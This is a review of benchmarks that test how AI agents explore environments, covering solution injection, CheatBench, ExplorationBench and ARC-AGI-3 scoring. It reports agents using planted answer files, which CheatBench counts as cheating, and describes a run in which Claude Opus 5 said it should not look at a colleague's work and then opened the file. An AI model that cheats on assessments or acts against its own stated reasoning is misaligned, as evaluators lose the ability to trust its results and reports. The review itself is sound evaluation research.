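Ye and colleagues tried rewarding exploration directly. Using Group Relative Policy Optimization, they had the model make eight attempts from the same starting point, scored each one, and made those that scored above the group's average more likely in future. They scored exploration attempts by ECC and task attempts by success or failure. Their main version used five task attempts for every exploration attempt. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average success rate when it went straight to the task and when it explored first, which they call Explore-then-Act.

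| Training | Straight to the task | Explore-then-Act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task success only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the models that had trained on coverage. The model with both kinds of training gained 2.3 points, but it used extra steps before the task, which the success rate does not account for. If those steps came out of the task's budget, the gain might not be worth it. The gain from 73.9% to 77.2% is more persuasive because it required no extra steps at test time. Training on coverage alone, with no reward for completing tasks, doubled the success rate, probably in part because the model learned which commands work.

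In failed runs, the training also cut the rate of repeated actions from 63.4% to 24.9% and raised the rate of recovery from errors from zero to 20.1%. When Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what an action required, or added similar-looking distractors to the household, performance fell less for the model with both kinds of training than for the model trained only on tasks. This makes it less likely that the model had just memorised where things are. Once a model has trained on ECC, though, a high ECC is weak evidence of general exploring ability, so a tester should rely on results like these instead.

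### Quizzing the agent afterwards

In Task2Quiz (January 2026), Liu and colleagues quiz agents after a text game. The quiz covers 30 environments and 224 tasks, with 1,967 questions about where things are, which rooms connect, which direction one room is from another, which key fits which lock, and what state an object is in. A program generates the questions and answers from the game's data. A quiz tests only what an agent can state, which may differ from what it can apply.

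Agents did best on questions about locations and usually worst on questions about the state of objects. GPT-5.1 answered 62.5% of location questions correctly but only 35.9% of state questions, and DeepSeek V3.2 answered 68.4% and 27.6%. An agent can often see where something is when it enters a room, but it learns that a box is locked only by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues conclude that too little exploration is the main limit on performance, ahead of poor memory. Agents learn to finish tasks in few moves, so they skip actions, such as trying to open a box, that would reveal an object's state.

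The quiz scores are weak support for this conclusion, though it may be right. An agent that has never tried the box gets full marks for answering "not answerable". Liu and colleagues adopted this rule so that agents would lose marks for poor memory or reasoning, not for failing to explore. A low score on states therefore means agents misremembered what they had seen, reasoned badly from it, or guessed about things they had not seen. The rule may be why Qwen3-32B, which completed the fewest tasks, had the highest score on states (43.7%). A better measure of exploration would be the share of questions that each agent had seen enough to answer.

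Liu and colleagues gave three of the models either their full history or one of three memory systems, which store and retrieve selected information. In all nine combinations of model and memory system, task success was lower than with the full history. Quiz scores were lower in seven combinations and slightly higher in two. GLM-4.6, for example, scored 52.4% on the quiz with its full history and between 46.2% and 51.7% with a memory system. An agent that explores competently can therefore score poorly because of its memory system.

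### Planting a solution

Engländer and colleagues plant complete solutions for agents to find, a method they call "solution injection". On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, and on SWE-bench Verified, the solution is a file named solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it is a command listed in the help text. An agent discovers the solution when a command's output reveals it, and interacts with it when one of the agent's commands refers to it, for instance to read or run the file.

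They give each agent n attempts at every task, usually ten. If the agent discovers the solution in c_disc of them and interacts with it in c_int, the two scores are

discovery@k = E[1 − C(n − c_disc, k) / C(n, k)]

interaction@k = E[1 − C(n − c_int, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and E is the average over tasks. The fraction is the chance that the event happens in none of k randomly picked attempts, so each score is the chance that it happens in at least one. Suppose an agent discovers the solution to a task in eight of ten attempts and interacts with it in four. Discovery@1 is 80% and interaction@1 is 40%, but interaction@3 is 1 − C(6, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 20/120, or about 83%. A score for many attempts can therefore be high even when the agent ignores the solution in most attempts.

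| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b: discovered / interacted | GLM-4.7: discovered / interacted | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned: discovered / interacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% / 37.1% | 78.6% / 49.9% | 79.7% / 50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 98.2% / 17.4% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 93.9% / 14.8% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% / 0.5% | 100.0% / 0.3% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The discovery rates for AppWorld are not evidence of exploration, because the prompt includes an instruction to open the help text that lists the command. The interaction counts are also approximate, because an interaction is counted only if the agent's command names the solution. An agent that printed every file in the directory with one general command could read the solution without adding to the count.

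Several features of the set-up affected how often agents used the solution:

- **Tools.** On SWE-bench Verified, adding a file-editing tool to a plain command line raised task success but lowered interaction. For gpt-oss-120b, interaction fell from 16.0% to 8.4% in one harness and from 17.4% to 11.3% in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing and look around less.
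- **Reasoning effort.** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with 17.7% of the solutions it discovered at low effort and 45.7% at high effort. In AppWorld its rate stayed near zero at every level.
- **Prompts.** Interaction on Terminal-Bench was 23.1% with a basic prompt, 29.3% when the prompt asked the agent to explore first, and 37.1% when it also told the agent to investigate every file. The last prompt also gave the best success rate on the original benchmark, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic one. It is uncertain how much the instruction about files contributed, because the published text of another prompt contains the same instruction and reached only 30.6%.

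The effect of narrow fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broad range of terminal tasks. In AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy solved more tasks in a single attempt (44.2% compared with 34.5%) but interacted with the solution less (3.7% compared with 6.3%). Given ten attempts at each task, it solved slightly fewer tasks than the other copy, which suggests its attempts were less varied.

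On Terminal-Bench the narrow copy also interacted less (40.8% compared with 50.3%), but it had discovered fewer solutions. Dividing interaction by discovery gives about 62% for the narrow copy and 63% for the broad one, so narrow training seems to have reduced how much the agent found there but hardly affected how often it used what it found. Specialised training does not always make an agent less likely to use what it finds. A third copy, trained only on code repair, interacted more than the broad copy on SWE-bench Verified (21.5% compared with 14.8%).

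### Whether ignoring a solution means a lack of curiosity

Engländer and colleagues conclude that current agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. But an agent might also not use the solution because it distrusts the file or because using it looks like cheating.

To test whether agents ignored solutions out of distrust, the researchers had a second model, GLM-4.7, read what each agent wrote in the three turns after seeing a solution it did not use, and sort the cases into five categories. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. On SWE-bench Verified, more than 96% of the cases contained no mention of the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the solution in 50.0% of cases, and in another 44.6% it mentioned the solution and carried on without explanation. In the cases where it mentioned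 the solution, the agent had at least registered that the file existed, so the main discussion's claim that agents proceed as if they had never seen it is an overstatement.

None of the five categories covered worries about cheating. The closest, a stated preference for solving the task independently, accounted for at most 4.9% of cases. The prompts could have encouraged such worries, because they told agents to complete the task "all by yourself" and that they would be graded. However, "all by yourself" meant not asking the user for help, and the Terminal-Bench prompt also told agents to investigate every file.

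The best evidence against the cheating explanation comes from changing the solution's file name. When Engländer and colleagues put the Terminal-Bench solution in README.md, a name that doesn't suggest an answer key, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as with solution.sh. Reluctance to use a labelled solution can hardly explain why the agent ignored an ordinary README in the other runs. In another test, the researchers added a message when the agent found the solution, asking it to reflect on whether anything it had seen was relevant. Interaction rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. This is consistent with inattention, though the agent may also have taken the message as permission.

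Inattention is a good explanation for many of the missed solutions in Terminal-Bench. This explanation is weaker for AppWorld, where the help text described the command as returning the solution and no version had a neutral label. Researchers could test this directly by telling some agents that they may use anything they find, telling others nothing, and comparing their interaction rates.

Stronger models often do follow up such discoveries. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer agents assignments, most of which contained a planted clue leading to a reference answer. The assignments implied independent work, so they counted pursuing the answer as cheating, where Engländer and colleagues would have counted it as curiosity. The overall cheating score, which also covers some other behaviour, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks,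 the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than the newer models and acted on fewer of those they found.

Ignoring a planted answer is therefore not a general trait of current agents. *CheatBench* did not repeat the solution-injection experiment, so it doesn't show how large the gap between discovery and interaction would now be on the original three benchmarks. It does show that the interaction rate is ambiguous for a strong model, because a low rate could mean that the model overlooked the answer or declined to cheat, and a high rate could mean curiosity or cheating. An agent's own statements may not resolve this ambiguity. In one run that Phan and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the file with its next command.

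Tests without an answer key avoid this problem. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, mostly small or older, the working files of a public service, such as a hospital's staffing plan, with prompts as open as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something, but only half involved reading the records.

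An agent that writes nothing when nobody has asked for anything is not necessarily at fault, so a more revealing prompt is "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The files contained problems that the team could act on, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data. Nine of the models named at least one of these problems in 59% of runs, which shows that they had noticed it, but worked on one in only 3.1%. In about a third of runs they said that they needed an instruction, so much of the gap may come from waiting to be told what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older Claude model for this prompt, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs. In 35% of them it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, so testers need to check whether an agent uses its findings correctly as well as how often it uses them.

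## Testing whether an agent learns hidden rules from its own experiments

An agent can find a planted solution file by opening the right directory, but it has to infer an environment's hidden rules from the results of its own experiments. This ability is hard to test because the rules must be new to the agent, so that it can't recall them, but known to the testers, so that they can mark its answers. School physics isn't new to the agent, and testers may need years of observation to check a new scientific hypothesis.

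*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) meets both requirements with two small artificial worlds that a computer can execute. AlienCode is a programming language, and AlienLogic is a system for writing formal proofs. Each comes with a manual that describes normal behaviour, so it is wrong wherever the designers changed a rule.

### Worlds that contradict their manual

In AlienCode, the command EMIT prints a value, but EMIT(100) prints 127. The interpreter silently combines every integer in the main program with 27 using XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ:

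| Number | Binary |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1100100 |
| 27 | 0011011 |
| 127 (the result) | 1111111 |

Inside a function, the interpreter uses 53 instead of 27. PLUCK, which takes an item from a list, counts positions from one, although the manual describes it as counting from zero. SHATTER multiplies, and no built-in operation adds, so an agent has to build addition from other operations. There are 31 rules to discover, plus eight red herrings.

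An agent often needs one rule to find another. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had already worked out the XOR rule from the worked examples and wanted to test PLUCK on the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. To ask for positions 0, 1, 2 and −1 (the last item), it wrote 27, 26, 25 and −28, which the XOR rule converts to those positions. According to the manual, the calls should have returned 1, 2, 3 and 4, but they returned 4, 1, 2 and 3 because PLUCK is off by one. By the end of that round, the number of rules the agent stated correctly had risen from 8 to 28 and its accuracy on new tasks from 11.0% to 81.9%, though the round also included other probes.

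AlienLogic has 24 altered rules of inference. One of them allows a proof to cite each premise only once, which makes some ordinary theorems unprovable. The agent gets credit for such a theorem only if it declines to prove it.

Prior knowledge is of little use in AlienCode, where no run scored above 15.7% before exploring. In AlienLogic, agents started at 33.8% to 51.9% because the changes leave part of standard logic intact, so a final score there should be compared with the starting score. A drawback of using rules that contradict familiar ones is that an agent may discover a rule and then slip back into its old habits, which is a different failure from exploring badly. The protection against prior knowledge would also weaken if the rules entered a later model's training data, although a tester could change constants such as 27.

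### The protocol

1. Every agent receives the flawed manual and the same worked examples, ten in AlienCode and eight in AlienLogic. These teach the basic syntax, so that later gains do not come merely from learning how to write a valid program.
2. The agent explores for four rounds of up to 12 tool calls each. It runs programs or submits proofs of its own choosing and sees the results. One call in AlienCode can test several things at once.
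3. Before the first round and after every round, the tester makes copies of the conversation with the tools switched off. In these copies, the agent states the rules it believes and attempts 70 held-out tasks, three times each. The tester then discards the copies, so the agent learns nothing from the test.
4. An interpreter or proof checker marks the answers. The score is the average over all tasks and attempts, and a program passes only if it works on every one of the tester's private inputs.

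Here the agent's score comes from a test after exploration, not from its play as in *ARC-AGI-3*. The model has fixed weights and no external memory, so it must keep everything it learns in its context window.

The protocol limits tool calls but records token use without limiting it, and agents differed greatly in how many tokens they used. In its best AlienCode run, Grok 4.6 scored 69.0% with 0.50 million tokens, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 59.5% with 10.85 million. A tester who pays for tokens might therefore prefer a system other than the highest scorer.

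### What each control isolates

An agent could improve over four rounds because it chose good probes, because any evidence would have helped, or because it had more time to think. Zhang and colleagues ran ten systems under several conditions to tell these causes apart. Where possible, the table gives the median final accuracy across the systems.

| Condition | What it helps to isolate | AlienCode | AlienLogic |
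|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses its probes (best of three runs) | Reference for the other conditions | 67.4% | 75.7% |
| Replay: the agent receives the probes from its system's best run | The effect of choosing | 41.2% | Tied with self-chosen probes |
| Fixed probes: every agent receives the same random sequence | The effect of which probes are run | 5.7% | 22.1 points below replay |
| No feedback: the agent gets extra turns but no results | The effect of more thinking | 0.5% to 11.0% | 14.3 points worse to 13.3 better than with no extra turns |
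| Full rules: the agent receives all the rules before exploring | Finding rules as opposed to using them | 53.1% | 98.1% |

Additional thinking does not explain the gains in AlienCode, and in one case it did harm. Kimi K3 stated 16 rules correctly after the worked examples but only one after four rounds without feedback, because it abandoned correct explanations.

The fixed-probe result is also convincing, but narrow. A program generated the sequence at random from valid templates, so the result shows that random evidence is nearly useless in AlienCode. Showing that the agents chose their probes well would require a further control, with probes designed by someone who knows the rules.

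Replay is a yoked control, in which a second copy of the agent receives the first copy's probes instead of choosing its own. Because AlienCode is deterministic, both copies see exactly the same results. Self-chosen probes did better than replay for nine of the ten systems, and the median advantage across all ten was 17.4 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to designing the experiments.

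This conclusion seems too strong, because it rests on comparing the best of three self-directed runs with a single replay. The best run probably scored well partly through luck in interpreting the results, which a replay may not repeat. If each system's three runs are averaged instead, the median score for self-chosen probes is 43.0%, barely above the 41.2% for replay. This comparison is not quite fair either, because the replays used probes from the best run, which should give them an advantage over an average run.

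AlienCode reports several replays for only one system, Hy4 preview. They scored 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%, an average of 34.6%. Hy4's self-directed runs averaged 30.2%, but the best reached 63.3%. Choosing its own probes therefore appears to have helped Hy4 a great deal if the replay average is compared with its best run, but not at all if it is compared with the average run. A better experiment would replay every run several times, including the bad ones, and compare each replay with its original.

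In AlienLogic, self-chosen probes also had the advantage of being the best of three, but they only tied with replay. The claim that choosing adds nothing in AlienLogic is therefore better supported than the claim that it adds a lot in AlienCode.

### Why choosing might help in one world only

If choosing does matter more in AlienCode, research on people offers a possible reason. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) argue that learners collect data to test their own current hypothesis, and that the same data can be less useful to somebody else. For example, the PLUCK probe is a good test for an agent that has worked out that 27 stands for 0, but would confuse one that has not. A replay gives an agent the probes chosen by another copy of the same model, but by that point the two copies may have formed different hypotheses.

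Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do it yourself*, tried to remove this mismatch in a study of 95 children aged five to seven who were learning what determines how much water an object displaces. Some children predicted the result of each experiment, while the others watched predictions that the researchers had matched to their initial beliefs. None of the children chose the experiments, so both groups saw the same evidence, but those who made predictions scored 75% on a later transfer test and the others scored 67%. The difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test. Brod and colleagues partly attribute it to a feeling of agency, which may have no counterpart in a language model. They also suggest that predicting leads a learner to evaluate competing hypotheses more thoroughly, which could apply to an agent. A tester could check this by asking the agent to predict the result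 of each replayed probe before seeing it.

Practice may be a better explanation. An agent that designs its own AlienCode probes has to write programs under the strange rules, as most of the held-out tasks also require. In 26 of 30 runs, agents that received the full rules after exploring did better than the same system given the rules from the start, by a median of 14.5 points. In AlienLogic, exploring first made no such difference, and agents given the rules scored at least 95.7%. The difficulty there is finding the rules, so good evidence should be about equally useful whether or not the agent chose it.

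Zhang and colleagues also report that systems score higher in AlienCode when they discover the rules than when they are given the full rules. The best runs of seven of the ten systems beat the full-rules score, but the average run did so for only five.

### Stating a rule and using it

Agents solved 73.4% of AlienCode tasks when their final report correctly stated every rule the task needed, and 34.6% when the report got at least one of those rules wrong. An agent can evidently know a rule without applying it, or apply one that it cannot state correctly. The reports are useful for diagnosis, but they do not count towards the score and should not replace it.

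Counting correct rules can also be misleading, because far more tasks depend on some rules than on others. One Kimi K3 run finished with 22 of the 31 rules stated correctly but solved only 5.7% of the tasks. When it had to write a function that returns the last item of a list, it reasoned that PLUCK needed position 0 and that writing 27 would produce a 0. But inside a function, the interpreter turns 53 into 0 and 27 into 46, so the program failed. The agent had stated the rule about 53 before it began exploring but later dropped it. That rule is needed for 69 of the 70 tasks. Another Kimi K3 run wrote 53 in the same task, got it right, and solved 79.0% of the tasks overall.

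Two other rules, the shift in PLUCK and a similar shift in CARVE, which takes a slice of a list, affect 51 of the tasks. In each system's best AlienCode run, a single round supplied between 47% and 92% of the total gain. Of the 13 times that accuracy rose by at least 30 points in a round, 12 came when the agent's report newly stated the CARVE rule correctly. The choice of tasks at least partly explains these jumps, which can look like sudden insight. When most tasks need the same few rules, accuracy can stay low for a long time while the agent learns other things. In the unsuccessful Kimi K3 run, the agent stated more rules correctly after every round, but its accuracy never rose above 15.2%.

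Further exploration can also make an agent worse. Six of the 30 AlienCode runs and one of the 30 AlienLogic runs ended at least three points below an earlier score. In AlienLogic, Gemini 3.8 Flash at first correctly declined to prove a theorem because the proof would have to cite the premise "p and not p" twice. It later decided it could get around the restriction by copying the premise. Copying works for a simple premise but not for one containing "and", so its new answer was wrong. Its overall accuracy fell from 61.4% to 54.3% in that round and recovered only to 59.5%. But two systems made their largest AlienCode gains in the last round, so four rounds may have been too few to show what they could learn.

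### How much runs differ

Scores from three runs of the same system with the same budget differed by up to 73.3 points in AlienCode and up to 20.9 points in AlienLogic. Neither differences in effort nor noise in the final test explain the AlienCode gap. Every AlienCode run used at least 45 of its 48 tool calls, and when an agent answered the tasks repeatedly after the same exploration, its scores had a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points.

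The variation is so large because all 70 tasks depend on one exploration. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, by contrast runs each task separately. The same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancelled out. In AlienCode, one missed rule can spoil nearly every task. A run with 70 tasks and three attempts at each produces 210 marks, but together they are closer to a single observation of how well a system explores.

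This also weakens another main finding. The systems' ranks in the two worlds correlate at only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that exploration ability varies across settings. Grok 4.6, for example, ranks fifth in AlienCode and first in AlienLogic. But eight of the ten AlienLogic scores lie between 73.8% and 81.0%, a much narrower range than the gap between some systems' own runs. Their order could easily change in a repeat of the experiment, and unreliable rankings tend to correlate poorly even when the underlying ability is the same.

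Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. Even when test questions are independent, a single run can be misleading. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that 29.3% of single-run comparisons of four models on 200 questions ranked them differently from the full set of runs. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace in which early decisions affect everything that follows, used ten runs per model. Rankings from separate halves of those runs had an average correlation of 0.898, so five runs were enough for a fairly stable ranking. An AlienCode comparison might need more than five, especially between systems with similar averages.

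### Best of three or mean of three

With so much variation, the ranking depends on how the tester combines the runs. Zhang and colleagues rank systems by their best run and also report the mean. The table shows seven of the ten systems in AlienCode.

| System | Best run | Worst run | Mean | Rank by best | Rank by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 49.0% | 73.5% | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 73.8% | 79.5% | 2 | 1 |
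| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 6.2% | 39.7% | 3= | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 5.7% | 38.7% | 3= | 7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 69.0% | 37.1% | 53.2% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.7% | 61.4% | 64.0% | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.5% | 23.3% | 46.3% | 8 | 5 |

The figures in the table imply that Kimi K3's middle run scored about 31% and Qwen3.8-Max's about 65%. Someone who can do only one run would probably do better with Qwen, since all three of its runs beat two of Kimi's. Kimi would be the better choice for someone who can do three runs and tell which one went best. Even the order by mean is uncertain, because Kimi's results are so scattered that the standard error of its mean is about 21 points, and the two means are only 25 points apart.

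The best-of-three score always comes from one complete run, not from combining the best answers of several runs. It tends to rise with the number of runs, so a best-of-three score should not be compared with a best-of-ten. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) defends looking at the best run when the aim is discovery, because what matters to the scientific problem is one run with a new insight. This is reasonable if somebody can recognise the good run. In ExplorationBench, the tester identifies it using the held-out tasks, which a user would not have.

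Agents do not reliably pick out their own best work. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SciLaws-Bench, in which agents look for formulas that explain scientific data. In one test, GPT-5.4-mini produced several candidate laws for each problem in separate runs and then chose among them. Going from five candidates to 20 raised the best available score by 4.5 points for fit to the data and 5.3 points for scientific validity, but the scores of the laws the model chose rose by less than two points on each measure. With five candidates, 60% of its choices were worse than another candidate on at least one measure and better on neither. A best-of-n score is therefore an upper limit on what a user will get, unless the user has a separate way to check the results.

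### What other discovery benchmarks score

ExplorationBench scores what an agent can do with its discoveries on new tasks, while other benchmarks mostly score the discovery itself. *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) presents 120 scientific problems in a simulated world and separately scores whether the agent completed the task, took the relevant steps, and stated the correct explanation. In one problem, the agent has to tune a reactor by discovering that a crystal's resonance frequency is 96 times its density reading plus 102. An agent that tries every frequency could complete the task without discovering the formula. Human scientists sometimes tried every option in this way when they were stuck, and they completed 66% of the harder tasks but scored only 55% for explanation. The agents in the study used GPT-4o and did much worse, but that model is now several generations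 old.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests discovery in simulated physics experiments that alter familiar laws, for instance by changing an exponent. It scores whether the agent's equation has the right mathematical form, ignoring the values of constants, and separately scores how well the equation predicts. GPT-5 found the right form in 75.9% of tasks, the best result among 11 models at the time. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a later benchmark with more unusual force laws, argues that interactive physics tests in general leave out much of the conceptual work of science, because they give agents the relevant variables and only change the parameters of known laws.

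NewtonBench includes measurement noise, which AlienCode and AlienLogic lack. A tiny amount of noise cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the form of the equation by 12% to 16%. As the noise increased, accuracy kept falling while the prediction error stayed fairly stable, so an agent can predict well with the wrong law. A single contrary result is enough to reject a rule in a deterministic world, but in a noisy one the agent must also decide when a surprising result justifies repeating the experiment. ExplorationBench does not test this skill. It also does not test caution, because none of its probes can do lasting damage.

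SciLaws-Bench uses real data for one set of tasks and simulators for another. On the real data, Huang and colleagues score how well a proposed law fits measurements the agent has not seen, and separately score its validity, meaning whether it respects known scientific constraints. When two models' laws for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting law was also more valid only 53.6% of the time (counting ties in validity as half), which is little better than chance. In the simulators, each hidden law is a published formula with a new structural change. The agent chooses its own measurements, and its score depends on how much of the law's structure it recovers.

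To find out how much memory helps, Huang and colleagues asked each model to write down the published formulas from a description of the variables, before it saw any data. All fourteen models could do this for 11 of the 118 problems, and none could for 46. In the simulators, the models recovered at least the published part of the law in 92% of attempts on the problems they all knew and 61% on those none knew. But they recovered the complete hidden law in only 12% to 13% of attempts in either group. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, every model reproduced the published formula and none found the complete altered version.

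## Scoring exploration in games without instructions

An agent in ExplorationBench at least receives a manual, even if parts of it are wrong, and knows it will have to write programs or proofs. In *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal of each game by playing.

### Finding the rules and the goal

Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The controls differ between games but include at most five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so fast reactions do not help. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Every game has at least six levels. Random play sometimes completes the first level, and later levels add new mechanics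 to the earlier ones.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes one of the games, LS20. The player carries a symbol, rotates it by touching a marker until it matches a target, and has to finish before running out of energy. A new player sees only coloured shapes and can find out which one moves by pressing a few keys. The goal is harder to infer because the only direct evidence of it comes when a level ends. A player who completes the first level by luck still has to work out which feature of the final position mattered.

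Inferring the goal is not scored separately. An agent that has learned what every key does but not what the goal is gets zero for the level, the same as an agent that has learned nothing. To tell the two apart, a tester has to read the trajectories. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays, along with the models' reasoning, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

### From moves to a score

Scoring counts only the moves that the agent submits to the game. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), whose agent builds a simulator of each game, counts resets as moves but does not count simulated play. One total covers both exploration and execution because a player uses the same moves for both.

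The human baseline comes from ten members of the public per game, who played it for the first time without instructions. For each level, the foundation ranks the finishers by how many moves they took and uses the upper median, which is third place if four or five people finished. A game qualifies only if at least two people completed every level. The baseline therefore leaves out everyone who got stuck, and on a hard final level it may be based on only two players.

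This makes 100% a higher standard than average human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

If the baseline for level l is hₗ moves and the agent takes aₗ, its score for that level is

Sₗ = min(1.15, hₗ / aₗ)²

If people finish a level in 20 moves and an agent needs 40, the agent scores (20/40)² = 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which the foundation considers too generous. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

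Each level has a weight equal to its number, and a level the agent does not complete scores zero. The score for a game is

E = min(Σ l over completed levels / Σ l over all levels, Σ l × Sₗ / Σ l over all levels)

Because of the first term, very efficient play on some levels cannot make up for leaving others unfinished. The final result, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), is the average over all games. The table shows the calculation for a shortened game with five levels.

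| Level | Weight | People's moves | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 25 | 132% | 5.29 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 8.85/15 = 59.0%. This is under the limit of 10/15 = 66.7% for completing the first four levels.

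The agent scores 132% on level 4 because the formula in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the limit of 1.15 along with the ratio. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and Zhao and colleagues apply the limit after squaring, which would lower this agent's result to 54.4%. Comparing scores from different groups therefore requires checking which version each group used.

### What the score rewards and what it leaves free

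Because of the weights, extra moves lower the score least at the start of a game. The agent in the table used 30 more moves than people did on level 1, which lowered its game score by only 6.25 points. If it used those moves to test every key, and this helped it match people on level 3 and beat them on level 4, the exploration was worth the lost points.

ARC Prize limits this strategy by stopping an agent that uses five times the human baseline on a level. The foundation argues that the rule hardly affects scores, since finishing at that point would earn only 4% for the level. But if the stop ends the whole game, as the description suggests, the agent also can't attempt the later levels, which account for most of the score. An agent that learns slowly but would have played well afterwards can therefore score about as badly as one that never learns.

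Liew's May 2026 analysis, *Explore Before You Solve*, describes the agent's choice as a trade-off between speed (few moves in total) and depth (information gained per exploratory move). In a simple version, two rules are equally likely and a single test move reveals which is true. The right plan then takes five moves, while the wrong plan wastes 100. An agent that tests first always needs six moves, but one that guesses needs 52.5 on average. Testing first saves moves on average whenever the wrong plan wastes over two moves more than the right plan takes.

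Liew interprets the squared score as a penalty that is mild for small departures from the best balance and grows steeply for large ones. This interpretation depends on an assumption that Liew proves only for simple environments. Even in those environments, Liew's calculation gives a loss that grows in proportion to the missing exploration, so small departures do not cause disproportionately small losses.

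The experiments add little support, because with a very small model, one exploratory move and five each led to wins in four of the 25 public games. Liew also claims that trivial strategies, including a single blind move, can win every public game. But a game has at least six levels, so one move can't complete it legitimately, and Liew found a software fault that recorded a win after an invalid click in 18 of the games. The foundation also required that a million random moves should not beat any level after the first. The simple example is still a good guide to when probing is worth a move, but the claim about trivial wins should not count against the benchmark until someone checks it on repaired software.

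Only moves affect the score, so systems with similar results can differ greatly in how many tokens and how much computing time they use. The foundation publishes the cost of each run alongside its score. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, cites research in which two specialised harnesses used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as an agent that kept its history in an external log, with similar results. RHAE therefore suits settings where actions take far more time or money than thinking, such as slow laboratory experiments.

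### Scores from March to November 2026

*ARC-AGI-3* has three sets of games, and scores from different sets are not interchangeable. The 25 public games are for demonstration and are deliberately easier. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which could leak because it sends them through the companies' interfaces. The competition uses another 55 games that are fully private.

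At launch, the four leading models tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 1.5% for that model around the start of June. It also describes a small change to the standard test, a revised prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes from one turn to the next. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at the only level of reasoning effort the foundation had time to test, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

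Since September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has had two kinds of official result. One uses a Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other uses a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
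| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The highest November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one number per model without naming the harness. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the two Standard scores for November in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Since the leaderboard has only two harnesses, Fable's 97.7% presumably comes from the adapter.

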